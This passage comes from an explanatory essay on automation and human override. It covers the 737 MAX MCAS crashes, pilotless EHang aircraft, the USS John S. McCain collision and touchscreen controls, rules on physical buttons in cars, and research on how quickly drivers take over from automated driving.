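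MCAS was so powerful because it tilted the whole horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the back of the aircraft. With the column, the pilot moves the elevator, a smaller panel hinged to the stabiliser's rear edge. Pilots can also tilt the stabiliser, which they call trimming, so that they don't have to hold the column against a steady force. They normally do this with a thumb switch that runs an electric motor, and MCAS used the same motor. If the stabiliser tilts far enough towards nose-down, the elevator cannot make up for it, even with the column all the way back.

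#### The sensor and the repeated commands

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 with 189 people aboard, a supplier had miscalibrated the left sensor, and it read about 21 degrees too high. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157 aboard, the left sensor failed just after take-off. According to flight data published by the BEA, its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, while the right sensor's never exceeded 15.3. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the left sensor's vane. Comparing the two sensors would have caught either fault.

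MCAS then ran the trim motor for up to about nine seconds at a time. It stopped if the pilot trimmed the nose back up with the thumb switch, but started again five seconds after the pilot let go, because the false reading was still there. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before giving the controls to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The nose-down trim built up until the aircraft dived into the sea. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, sets out this sequence in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

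#### Why pulling the column did not work

Most pilots would instinctively pull the column against runaway trim, and on earlier 737s this would have worked. Those aircraft have switches under the column that cut off the trim motor when the pilot pulls against the trim. Boeing bypassed the switches for MCAS because it was meant to act in manoeuvres in which the pilot would already be pulling, but this removed the most natural way to override it. Pilots could not have known this because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

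Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise the problem and respond correctly within three seconds. It never tested repeated activations in the simulator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The Lion Air crew did not react as Boeing expected. They were also dealing with a control column shaking to warn of a stall, and with speed and altitude readings that disagreed.

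Pilots could stop MCAS for good with a pair of cutout switches that disconnect the trim motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and flew on to Jakarta. None of them had heard of MCAS, but they had a third pilot in the cockpit with no other duties. A crew could therefore override the software if someone thought to use the switches in time.

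#### Why the trim wheel was so hard to turn

After the Lion Air crash, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for this failure but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The instructions included using the cutout switches, and the crew of Ethiopian 302 did so. This disconnected the motor, so the pilots could only tilt the stabiliser back by hand, using the wheels beside their knees, which turn the mechanism through cables.

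The pilots couldn't turn the trim wheel because of the load on the screw that tilts the stabiliser. The load came from air pressing on the stabiliser, which was tilted nose-down, and on the elevator, which the pilots were pulling up to compensate. It grows with the square of the speed, so for the same angles it is about 2.4 times as great at 340 knots, the aircraft's normal maximum, as at 220 knots. Investigators concluded that the wheel was "not movable" above 220 knots if the trim was wrong by 2.5 degrees or more, according to Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*. Pilots can reduce the load by easing off the column while they turn the wheel, but then the nose drops, and this crew was close to the ground.

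They switched the motor back on, presumably to trim with the thumb switches. MCAS activated again and the aircraft went into its final dive. Both pilots had been pulling on the linked columns, which let them combine their strength, but the Ethiopian report, quoted by AirInsight, described the forces as "physically unmanageable" for the two of them.

#### Who was to blame

Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS, its dependence on a single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about what pilots would do. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but thought the crew could have recovered by following the procedures. The crew had left the engines at high power, so the aircraft kept accelerating, and the manual trim wheel became harder to turn as the speed increased. AIN (2022) reports that the Ethiopian draft did not examine whether the crew understood this. According to Flightradar24, the NTSB also wanted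 the probable cause to include the airline's failure to prepare its pilots, and the BEA agreed that the report neglected the crew's actions.

The NTSB is probably right that a crew who reduced power and trimmed the nose up before using the cutout switches would have survived. But two pilots had to carry out these steps in the right order, with a shaking column and false alarms, before the aircraft got too fast. Boeing had counted on pilots as the backup when it decided that a single sensor was good enough. The pilots had the authority to override MCAS and would bear the responsibility if they failed, but the design had taken away much of their ability to do it.

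Boeing's changes to MCAS support this interpretation. According to Boeing, MCAS now turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never trims further than a pilot can overcome with the column. The last change made MCAS something like the soft limits of the 777. It is odd that Boeing, which is known for trusting pilots, ever built it otherwise. One explanation is that Boeing treated MCAS as a minor adjustment to the feel of the controls, so nobody asked whether a pilot could overpower it.

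### The EHang EH216-S: no flight controls for the people on board

Some companies have decided that the person on board should have no say in flying. The Chinese firm EHang makes the EH216-S, an electric aircraft with two seats and 16 rotors that takes off vertically and follows a programmed route. It has no pilot or passenger flight controls, and staff on the ground supervise the flight.

China's aviation regulator approved the design with a type certificate, the factory with a production certificate and the aircraft with an airworthiness certificate. According to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026), in 2025 the regulator also gave Hey Airlines, EHang's joint venture in Hefei, an operating certificate for pilotless passenger flights. EHang says it has since completed more than 5,000 passenger flights there.

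It is harder to tell whether this is a commercial service. In August 2026 the company's press release *EHang's EH216-S Completes Central Asia's First Pilotless Human-Carrying eVTOL Flight* (2026) described the aircraft as "now commercially operated". That month a Chinese business journalist, 吴 (2026), reported in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* that people could book a flight at the Hefei site, but that in mid-July the site was still in trial operation and had no permission to sell tickets to the public. Regular paid service had not begun by late November, according to the investor page *EHang Aktie* (2026).

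EHang's founder, Hu Huazhi, blamed the delay on the authorities' caution after a serious accident in June. Although the accident involved a light sports plane with a pilot on board, EHang withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

Hu justifies leaving out the pilot mostly by predicting that low-altitude travel will eventually be pilotless and that regulators will need time to get there. EHang also says it wants to make safe, autonomous air travel accessible to everyone, and few people could use an aircraft that required its passengers to be pilots. But that is a reason for denying passengers the controls, which a company could also do by employing a pilot, as airlines do.

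The safety case therefore rests on the automation and the ground staff. EHang counts nearly 100,000 safe flights by the EH216 series. Even if none of them involved a fatal accident, the true fatal accident rate could be as high as one in about 33,000 flights, by the standard 95% bound for an event that has not yet happened. Airliners have a fatal accident roughly once in several million flights.

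An EH216-S has one advantage over an airliner in trouble, in that it is never far from a place to land. Its range is about 30 kilometres. When it carried a passenger in Japan's Yamanashi Prefecture in November 2026, it flew 380 metres along a runway, according to Africanews' *Japan* (2026).

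## The destroyer John S. McCain and the return from touchscreens to physical controls

Unlike the passengers of an EH216-S, the crew of the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain had plenty of controls. But on 21 August 2017 they believed for about three minutes that the ship's steering had failed, when it was working and one of them had control of it without knowing. The ship turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died in the collision.

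A year before the collision, technicians had replaced the McCain's traditional controls with Northrop Grumman's Integrated Bridge and Navigation System. The helmsman still had a wheel, but sailors set propeller speed on a touchscreen and used its menus to pass control between stations. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for the news organisation ProPublica in 2019, report that the Navy wanted to reduce the number of crew. With the new system, as few as three sailors could run a bridge that had sometimes held a dozen or more.

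### How the crew lost the steering

The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, had stopped trusting the new system, which had issued 63 alerts that month, most of them about the steering. At about 4:35 a.m., as the ship approached the crowded Singapore Strait, he ordered the helmsman to put the system into "backup manual" mode, which allowed more direct control.

In the normal, computer-assisted mode, steering passes from one station to another only if the sailors at both stations press a button. In backup manual mode, another station can take the steering without anyone's agreement, so that the crew can still steer if an attack destroys the bridge. Sanchez had chosen backup manual mode because he thought it was safer, without realising that it removed the need for both stations to agree.

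At 5:19 he noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the speed at the same time. He ordered the crew to move the throttles to the lee helm, a neighbouring station, and leave the steering where it was. The helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, had steered the ship by himself only six times before.

At 5:20:39 control of the steering moved to the lee helm. The NTSB, which investigates ship and air accidents, concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken control by accident, according to findings reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*. All three sailors at the two stations denied transferring it. Bordeaux turned his wheel and nothing happened. A small box on each screen showed which station had control, in green text slightly larger than ordinary print, but neither he nor the sailor at the lee helm noticed it. Bordeaux called out a loss of steering, as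 his training required.

The helmsman had been holding the rudder between one and four degrees to the right to counter the current, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. When steering control moved to another station, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to turn slowly left.

#### The unlinked throttles

The McCain has two propeller shafts, and its throttles are normally "ganged", meaning that a change to one also changes the other. To move throttle control to the lee helm, a sailor had to transfer each shaft separately through a drop-down menu, and the crew unlinked the throttles in the process. The sailor had transferred only the left shaft when Bordeaux's call interrupted him, and the right shaft stayed under the helm's control for more than a minute. Dontrius Mitchell, at the lee helm, remembered checking the box to link the throttles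 again, but investigators found that they were still unlinked.

When an officer ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, Mitchell therefore slowed only the left shaft. According to Professional Mariner, the left shaft dropped to 44 revolutions per minute while the right stayed at 87, and the ship turned left faster. An order to slow to 5 knots made the imbalance worse. Sanchez remembered staring at an indicator that showed the rudder in the centre while his ship swung left.

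#### The red button

The helm had a large red button that would have returned the steering to Bordeaux immediately. The NTSB thinks the crew would probably have avoided the collision if they had pressed it when he first called out. But many sailors believed the button sent the steering to a backup station at the rear of the ship, which had its own red button.

Accounts differ about whether anyone on the bridge pressed the button. According to Professional Mariner's summary of the NTSB report, nobody did. Miller and colleagues say a sailor pressed it just after the backup station had taken control, which accidentally took control away from that station. The backup station also made the turn worse, because its rudder setting was already 33 degrees left when it took over. The crew matched the throttles and turned the rudder to the right too late to avoid a collision. The tanker hit the McCain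 3 minutes and 19 seconds after Bordeaux's call and tore a hole 28 feet wide in two sleeping compartments.

### Design, training and fatigue

The NTSB concluded in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the use of backup manual mode and the crew's failure to follow emergency procedures as contributing factors. It also found that the touchscreen system's design had made the crew's errors more likely.

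In its own report, summarised in gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Releases Report* (2017), the Navy had blamed the crew more directly, attributing the collision mainly to complacency, over-confidence and a failure to follow procedures. But it also acknowledged that nobody on the bridge had been properly trained to use the console when steering fails.

Training was seriously inadequate. The chief petty officer who was supposed to teach the sailors had received at most an hour of instruction. The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review* (2017) states that three of the people on the bridge were on loan from a cruiser with a very different console, and that two of them had qualification dates that matched the day they reported aboard. *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*, ProPublica's account of building a replica of the console, reports that the Navy's manual did not mention the button that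 links the throttles.

The crew were also exhausted. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the person at Mitchell's station had not slept at all that night. Sanchez had rejected advice to call extra sailors to the bridge early because he wanted them to rest.

A rested and well-trained crew would probably have found the missing steering in time. But warship crews are often tired, and the newest sailors often steer, so the Navy should have expected such people to use the system. It nonetheless prosecuted Sanchez and the chief petty officer, who both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Meanwhile, it sent every destroyer new instructions for using the system, which required captains to split steering and speed between two sailors, as Sanchez had done. He could still be faulted for waiting to split them until he was close to other ships, which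 the NTSB said had increased the risk.

### The Navy brings back the throttle

After the collision, the Navy surveyed its crews about their equipment. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, said the loss of physical throttles was probably the most common complaint, with sailors saying "just give us the throttles that we can use". He thought the Navy had made the controls far too complex, partly because shipbuilders had no specification for bridge design. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, but gives no survey figures.

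The Navy decided to add throttle levers to the destroyers with the new system and keep the touchscreens. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers*, anyone on the bridge can see from the levers whether the two shafts have different orders, and a lock holds the levers together.

Panbo's *U.S. Navy destroyers without physical throttles?* welcomes the levers but argues that touchscreen throttles were not a major factor in the collision. This is partly right, because levers would not have stopped control of the steering from moving to the wrong station, which began the accident. But the NTSB found that the mismatched throttles sped up the turn towards the tanker, and levers would have made the mismatch hard to miss. The NTSB also recommended that destroyers stay in computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency, so the Navy needed less manual steering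 as well as more physical throttles.

The Navy planned to install the first levers in summer 2020 and to refit 32 existing destroyers over about seven years. In May 2023, sailors from the destroyer Fitzgerald were still practising on shore because their ship did not yet have the new equipment (Sullivan, 2023, *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*). By 2025 the Navy was also introducing steering and propulsion software first developed for aircraft carriers, partly to reduce the differences between ships (Ell, 2025, *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors*).

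### What a physical control offers

A lever stays in one place, so a sailor can learn where it is and reach for it in the dark. A touchscreen can show a throttle in one menu and something else in the same spot in the next. Even when the layout is fixed, the glass feels the same everywhere, so the sailor has to look at the screen to find a control.

A lever's position can also show its state. According to the NTSB report quoted in Naval Technology's *US Navy to replace touchscreens with mechanical controls*, an operator can confirm by sight or touch whether mechanical throttles are working together. Other people can see this too. Boeing's linked control columns have the same advantage over Airbus's separate sidesticks.

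Finally, a lever resists movement, so the user can feel how far it has moved and a stray finger is unlikely to shift it. A former Navy technician told Miller and colleagues that technicians on some destroyers turned off the touchscreen steering because accidental taps were moving the rudder.

A physical control doesn't automatically have all these advantages. A lever that springs back to the centre after each use cannot show what the user last selected. Bordeaux's wheel was physical, but it did nothing once the software had transferred steering to another station. The red button was also physical and easy to find, but the crew were wrong about what it did. Levers at two stations can also be set to different positions, so a designer still has to decide what happens when control passes from one station to the other.

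### Buttons and screens in cars

In cars, the argument about touchscreens is about the smaller controls, such as those for the wipers, lights and heating. Drivers use these while they should be watching the road.

In 2022 the Swedish car magazine Vi Bilägare ran a test that critics of touchscreens still cite. It took 11 modern cars and a 2005 Volvo V70 to an airfield and timed how long a driver going 110 km/h needed to do several tasks, including turning on the heated seat and tuning the radio. The driver had time to get to know each car first. The tasks took 10 seconds in the old Volvo, which had buttons, and about 45 seconds in the slowest car, an MG Marvel R. In that time the Volvo travelled about 300 metres and the MG nearly 1.4 kilometres.

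The test measured how long the tasks took, not how long the driver looked away from the road, and the magazine's tasks cover only a small part of what drivers do. Drivers also finished in under 14 seconds in two cars with touchscreens, a Dacia Sandero and a Volvo C40. A simple screen can evidently come close to buttons, at least for someone who has practised.

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Toyota Research Institute have since studied the problem in a driving simulator. *Touchscreens in Motion* (2025) found that people used a touchscreen more slowly and less accurately while driving, and drifted more within their lane while using it. This is better evidence that touchscreens distract drivers, but it does not show how much buttons would help.

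### Euro NCAP's points for buttons

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings of up to five stars, began assessing these controls in 2026. According to Euro NCAP (2025), one reason was consumer feedback suggesting that buttons reduce distraction.

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) requires "direct physical input" for the indicators, gear selector, hazard lights, horn and emergency call. It also requires this for working the wipers by hand, switching on full beam and setting the cruise control speed. A direct physical input has to move when the driver presses it, give feedback the driver can feel, and be easy to find by touch. Euro NCAP may accept a control that does not move if it meets the other requirements and works for people with cold, wet, dirty or gloved hands. This is a sensible test for any emergency control, including the touchscreen a firefighter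 would use to move a Cybercab.

Euro NCAP lets carmakers put some controls, such as temperature and volume, on a touchscreen instead of buttons if each target is always accessible, large enough and well separated from the others. For a touchscreen away from the steering wheel, that normally means targets of at least 10 by 10 millimetres with 4 millimetres between them. Some less urgent functions, such as seat heating, can be up to two steps into a menu. Euro NCAP's *General Vehicle Controls Test Procedure* (2025) rules out anything deeper for the functions it tests.

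The incentive is small because all these controls together are worth only 5 of the 100 points for "Safe Driving", one of the four parts of the rating, and half of those 5 points are for comfort and entertainment. In 2026 a car needs only 60% in this part for five stars, according to Autocar India's *Euro NCAP to penalise cars without essential physical buttons from 2026*, so a carmaker could give up all 5 points and still reach 60% with other points. The testers also normally check the controls while the car is parked, so they find out whether the design follows the rules, but not how long a driver looks away from the road.

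### China's rules on buttons and steering wheels

China is making physical controls compulsory. In February 2026 its industry ministry proposed revising the national standard on vehicle controls to help drivers operate them without looking and rely less on screens (Internet Info Agency, 2026). On 17 August *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026), from the same outlet, still described the revision as a proposal. It reported that the draft covered 19 functions, including indicators, wipers and gear selection, and would apply to all newly manufactured vehicles from July 2027. By 29 August The Next Web (2026) was referring to the standard as GB 4094-2026, which suggests that the ministry had adopted it.

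Under the rule, drivers could no longer choose drive or reverse on the central screen, as they can in Teslas. The rule also requires buttons for the defroster, electric windows and the switch that cuts an electric car's power, according to AutoBuzz's *China says enough with touchscreens, mandates physical buttons from 2027*. Each physical control must have an operating area of at least 10 by 10 millimetres, the same minimum size Euro NCAP uses for touchscreen targets.

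China is also restricting the shape of steering wheels. CarSauce's *China Will Save Your Car's Interior* reports that this mainly affects the Tesla Model S and the Lexus RZ, which have offered an aircraft-style yoke without the top of the rim. Drivers who turn the wheel hand over hand expect a rim there. Yokes make more sense with steer-by-wire, the car's version of fly-by-wire, because the software can turn the road wheels further for a small movement of the driver's hands.

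### The case for screens

Carmakers have several reasons to prefer screens, but the main one is probably to save money on switches, as heise's *Chinese government demands buttons and switches for important functions* suggests. A car needs a screen for maps and the reversing camera anyway, so adding another function to it costs very little, while a button needs its own part and a place on the dashboard.

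Screens are also flexible. A modern car has far more settings than its dashboard has room for physical controls, and most drivers rarely change most of them. On a warship, this flexibility lets the crew steer from another station if they can no longer use the bridge, which is a much better reason to use screens than saving space.

A carmaker can improve a screen after selling the car, without replacing hardware, but an update can also move a control that the driver had learned to find. The Navy had a similar problem because Northrop Grumman kept improving its system, and sailors found different controls on different ships. Updates are therefore best suited to functions that nobody needs in a hurry.

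Voice control lets drivers keep their eyes on the road, and it is much better than buttons for entering an address. Euro NCAP requires it for entering addresses and calling contacts by name, but also requires an alternative in case it fails. Its testers read set phrases in their native language, so a good result is little evidence of how well the system understands a foreign accent. Speaking a command also takes longer than flicking a switch, which is a good reason not to rely on voice control for the horn or wipers.

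Distraction will matter less in cars that drive themselves, since a passenger can safely spend a minute looking through a menu. But passengers will still need to find some controls quickly. In the summer of 2026, China's market regulator oversaw a recall of four million cars because their emergency door releases were hard to find in the interior trim, according to The Next Web.

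## Experiments on drivers taking back the wheel

A driver who has to take over from a Level 3 system may have spent the past half hour reading and now have a few seconds to start driving again. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments, nearly all in simulators, on how long people need to take over and how well they drive afterwards.

### The stages of a takeover

When a Level 3 car detects something ahead that it cannot handle, such as a stretch of road without lane markings, it sends the driver a takeover request. This is usually a warning tone with a message or symbol on a display. Researchers use the term "time budget" for the time between the request and the moment the car reaches its limit.

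The driver then typically looks up within about a second and touches the wheel within about two. These reactions hardly vary between situations, probably because they are mostly reflex, according to a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*.

Drivers who trust the automation may have to move their foot further to reach the brake. Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka (2019), in *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system*, analysed ten people who used simulated adaptive cruise control and pressed paddles on the wheel to show how much they trusted it. Most of those who trusted it completely sometimes moved their right foot well away from the pedals. At the end of the last drive, a large trailer ahead swerved around a stopped vehicle, which the system was bad at detecting, and five of the ten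 drivers crashed. The more they had trusted the system, the later they tended to brake. However, the sample was very small, and the two most cautious drivers showed the opposite pattern in their foot movements.

Next the driver has to understand the scene, which is harder than looking at it. Someone who has been reading doesn't know what is behind the car or whether the next lane is free, and has to find out while deciding whether to brake, steer around the problem or carry on.

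Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to take over until the driver's first deliberate input. They commonly define that input as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way, because smaller movements may only be steadying the car.

After taking over, the driver has to deal with whatever caused the alert and settle back into manual driving, which researchers call stabilisation. Some drivers never manage it. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) describes an experiment in which people pressed the brake pedal and then did nothing else to avoid a collision. It also cites researchers who found stabilisation almost impossible in some situations and recommended that the car stop without asking the driver for help. A driver can therefore have a quick takeover time without really regaining control.

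At Level 2, the alert may come too late to be useful, or not come at all. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real Level 2 cars in situations their steering systems could not handle. The cars warned the driver about half a second before leaving the lane. Nobody can look up, understand the road and choose what to do in that time, so the driver has to be watching already.

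### Five seconds or seven

Many later studies adopted a seven-second time budget from *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013). The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a simulator of a car driving itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. They told the employees the system was flawless and gave them an absorbing visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and the system asked the driver to take over. From that request, half the drivers had five seconds before they would hit the crashed cars, and half had seven.

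The drivers with five seconds began braking after 2.1 seconds on average, and those with seven after 3.1 seconds. They started steering after 2.3 and 3.7 seconds. So the drivers with two more seconds took at least one second longer to act, and had the rest for the manoeuvre.

This was a sensible use of the time, because the faster reactions were generally worse. Drivers with five seconds checked their mirrors and blind spot less, and three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, even though they had no way of knowing that the middle lane was empty.

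A separate group drove the same route by hand and came upon the same crash. The people taking over from the automation braked and swerved two to three times as hard as the manual drivers, even when they had seven seconds to take over. The groups were small, with 5 to 15 people in each after Gold and colleagues excluded some, but the difference was large.

At 120 km/h a car covers 33 metres every second, so the crashed cars were 167 metres away with five seconds to go and 233 metres away with seven. A good car braking as hard as it can on a dry road, at about 8 metres per second squared, needs about 70 metres to stop. To stop in time, a driver with five seconds must be braking fully within 2.9 seconds, and one with seven seconds within 4.9. The average driver in the five-second group reacted with less than a second to spare.

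### The average driver and the slowest

Drivers take much longer to resume control when they are in no danger. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take over when nothing was wrong, as they might before leaving a motorway, while they were either watching the system or reading a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At the simulated speed of 70 mph, the slowest driver travelled about 800 metres before taking over. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

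The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports Eriksson and Stanton's conclusion that designers should plan for the whole range of drivers, not just the average. This is clearly right for a safety system, although the 25.7 seconds that one driver took may be a poor guide to what that driver could have done in an emergency, since people with no reason to hurry may finish the paragraph they are reading before they take over.

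*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary of this early research. It combines 129 studies with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the drivers saw a countdown that started at 60 seconds.

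Because many of the studies compared conditions directly, Zhang and colleagues could estimate what affects how quickly drivers take over. Holding a phone or tablet added about 1.3 seconds, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.3. Giving drivers more time to take over also added about 1.3 seconds. Alerts that drivers could hear or feel shortened the response by around 1.4 seconds compared with visual-only alerts, but few studies tested this. Age had no consistent effect.

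Practice made drivers one second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. An owner whose car works well may go months between urgent requests to take over, so their reaction is likely to be closer to a participant's first attempt than to later ones.

The 2.72-second figure is an average of averages, so individual drivers could have been far slower, and the groups with slower averages also had a wider spread. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that collisions come from the outliers. They also warn that the analysis covered how fast people took over, not how well. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

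### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 is the international rule under which many countries approve Level 3 motorway systems. The first version, adopted in 2020, allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must keep driving and then begin a controlled stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began.

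At 120 km/h, a car travels about 100 metres in 3 seconds, which is close to the average takeover time. It travels 233 metres in 7 seconds, the time many experiments give drivers to take over, and 333 metres in the regulation's 10 seconds.

The seven seconds in the experiment by Gold and colleagues and the ten seconds in the regulation measure different things. In the experiment, a driver who did nothing for seven seconds would have hit the crashed cars. Under the regulation, if the driver does nothing for ten seconds, the car slows down with its hazard lights on. A car approved under this rule therefore depends on its driver less than the definition of Level 3 requires. Stopping in a motorway lane is still dangerous, so a prompt takeover is much better.

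The controlled stop also takes up a lot of road, because the regulation generally limits braking to 4 metres per second squared so that following traffic can react. A car doing 120 km/h needs about 140 metres to stop at that rate, after covering 333 metres during the ten seconds' notice, which makes nearly half a kilometre in total. A car can give that much notice of a motorway exit, which is on its map, but its sensors are unlikely to detect crashed vehicles so far ahead. The regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself for sudden hazards. The ten seconds' notice is for problems that the car can detect in advance, or that allow it to keep driving for a while.

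The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took much longer to take back control than the regulation's ten-second limit. One way the regulation deals with this is by requiring the car to monitor the driver for signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate movements, and to warn a driver who seems unavailable.

### How much time is enough

Recent research has looked more at what happens after the driver's first input. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) had 57 people in a simulator take over at 100 km/h and steer around a crash, always with seven seconds' notice. Each person did this nine times, while the amount of traffic and the difficulty of a memory task varied.

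In heavier traffic, drivers came closer to a collision, braked and steered harder, felt more at risk and were less satisfied with how they had done. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision, but did not clearly change how hard they braked or steered. Seven seconds may therefore be enough on an empty road but too little on a busy motorway, where many people would most like the car to drive.

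Liang and colleagues also measured the "takeover buffer", the time left after the driver's first deliberate input. Drivers did best and felt most comfortable with a buffer of about five or six seconds. The researchers suggest that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add roughly five or six seconds.

This finding is weaker than it seems because every driver had the same seven seconds, so only those who reacted within one second had a six-second buffer. Drivers with long buffers may have done well because they were alert or skilled, in which case giving a slow driver six extra seconds would not make them drive like a fast one. To test this, researchers would have to vary the time budget.

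Experiments that varied the time budget generally found that more time helps up to a point. In a 2026 review, Liang and colleagues report recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. They found that very long budgets can backfire, because a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may treat the request as a false alarm. In one experiment, however, older drivers preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one.

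Adapting the warning time to the driver would help only if the car detected the problem early enough. Even if the car can predict that someone holding a tablet needs ten seconds to take over, it cannot give that much warning of an obstacle it detects five seconds away.

### Takeovers on real roads

Simulators are safe and repeatable, but the drivers know they can't get hurt. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in ordinary traffic. The cars had Level 2 systems, so the drivers were supposed to be watching the road and often took over without being asked. Some used openpilot, a driver-assistance system people can add to their own car, while others used the manufacturer's system and had openpilot record it.

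Wang and Zhou excluded takeovers in which the driver just wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, which left 6,206. In 66% of the cases where these drivers braked or steered, they started before the automation had switched off. During a takeover on the road, the driver and the car often briefly act at the same time.

In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was catching up with the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. For these, Wang and Zhou calculated the time to collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 78.5% of cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

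This shows that the danger often peaks after the driver has taken over, but not that the driver made things worse. A closing gap keeps closing until the brakes have had time to work, whether the driver or the automation applies them, and nobody knows what the automation would have done if the driver had not intervened. Wang and Zhou argue that the car should keep checking for a collision during this period, which seems reasonable.

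The recordings also suggest why people intervene. Wang and Zhou modeled how drivers brake using their behavior after taking over, then applied the model to the moments before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the vehicle ahead was looming larger than it would have been if a person had been braking, that is, when the car was braking later than they would have.

The drivers were mostly in North America, and many had volunteered recordings from equipment they had chosen to install, so they probably knew more about the limits of automation than most owners do. They were also supposed to be paying attention, so the study provides little evidence about how a Level 3 driver who has been watching a film would take back control.

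### Sleep and long drives

Some drivers will fall asleep during automated driving if they can. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) studied 24 people who had slept about four hours the night before. In a simulator with a reclining seat, they had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep while the car drove. The seat then raised them upright, and they had 30 seconds to press a button and take over on a straight, empty road.

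The length of the nap made little difference, but the depth of sleep just before the alarm mattered. Drivers made more errors after waking from deeper sleep than when they had already been awake. They were not clearly slower to take over, so an experiment that measured only takeover time would have missed the most serious effect. The clearest delays came after light sleep.

Recordings from electrodes on the drivers' scalps help explain this. After deeper sleep, their brains still showed a lot of the slow activity typical of sleep, while their hearts beat faster than usual. Tomzig and colleagues think the raised heart rate was a response to the stress of having to drive while half asleep. They recommend either not waking drivers from deeper sleep or giving them enough time to recover.

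Airlines have a similar problem with pilots who nap during a flight. Aviation guidelines recommend waiting 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer returned to duty less than a minute after waking, and seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 30 kilometres in 15 minutes. If it could reliably give a sleeping driver that much notice and drive itself safely in the meantime, it would hardly need the driver.

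Much less is known about drivers who stay awake through a long, dull journey. Participants had spent about 14 minutes in automated driving in the experiment by Gold and colleagues, and at most a minute in the 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse the length of the drive because many papers did not report it. This gap is serious because, as Bainbridge pointed out, attention fades after about half an hour of watching for something that rarely happens.

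### The Uber crash in Tempe

Test drivers of automated cars do this kind of watching for a living. On the night of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel of an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, as it drove itself through Tempe, Arizona. The car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its steering wheel and brake pedal worked, and Vasquez could have used either at any time.

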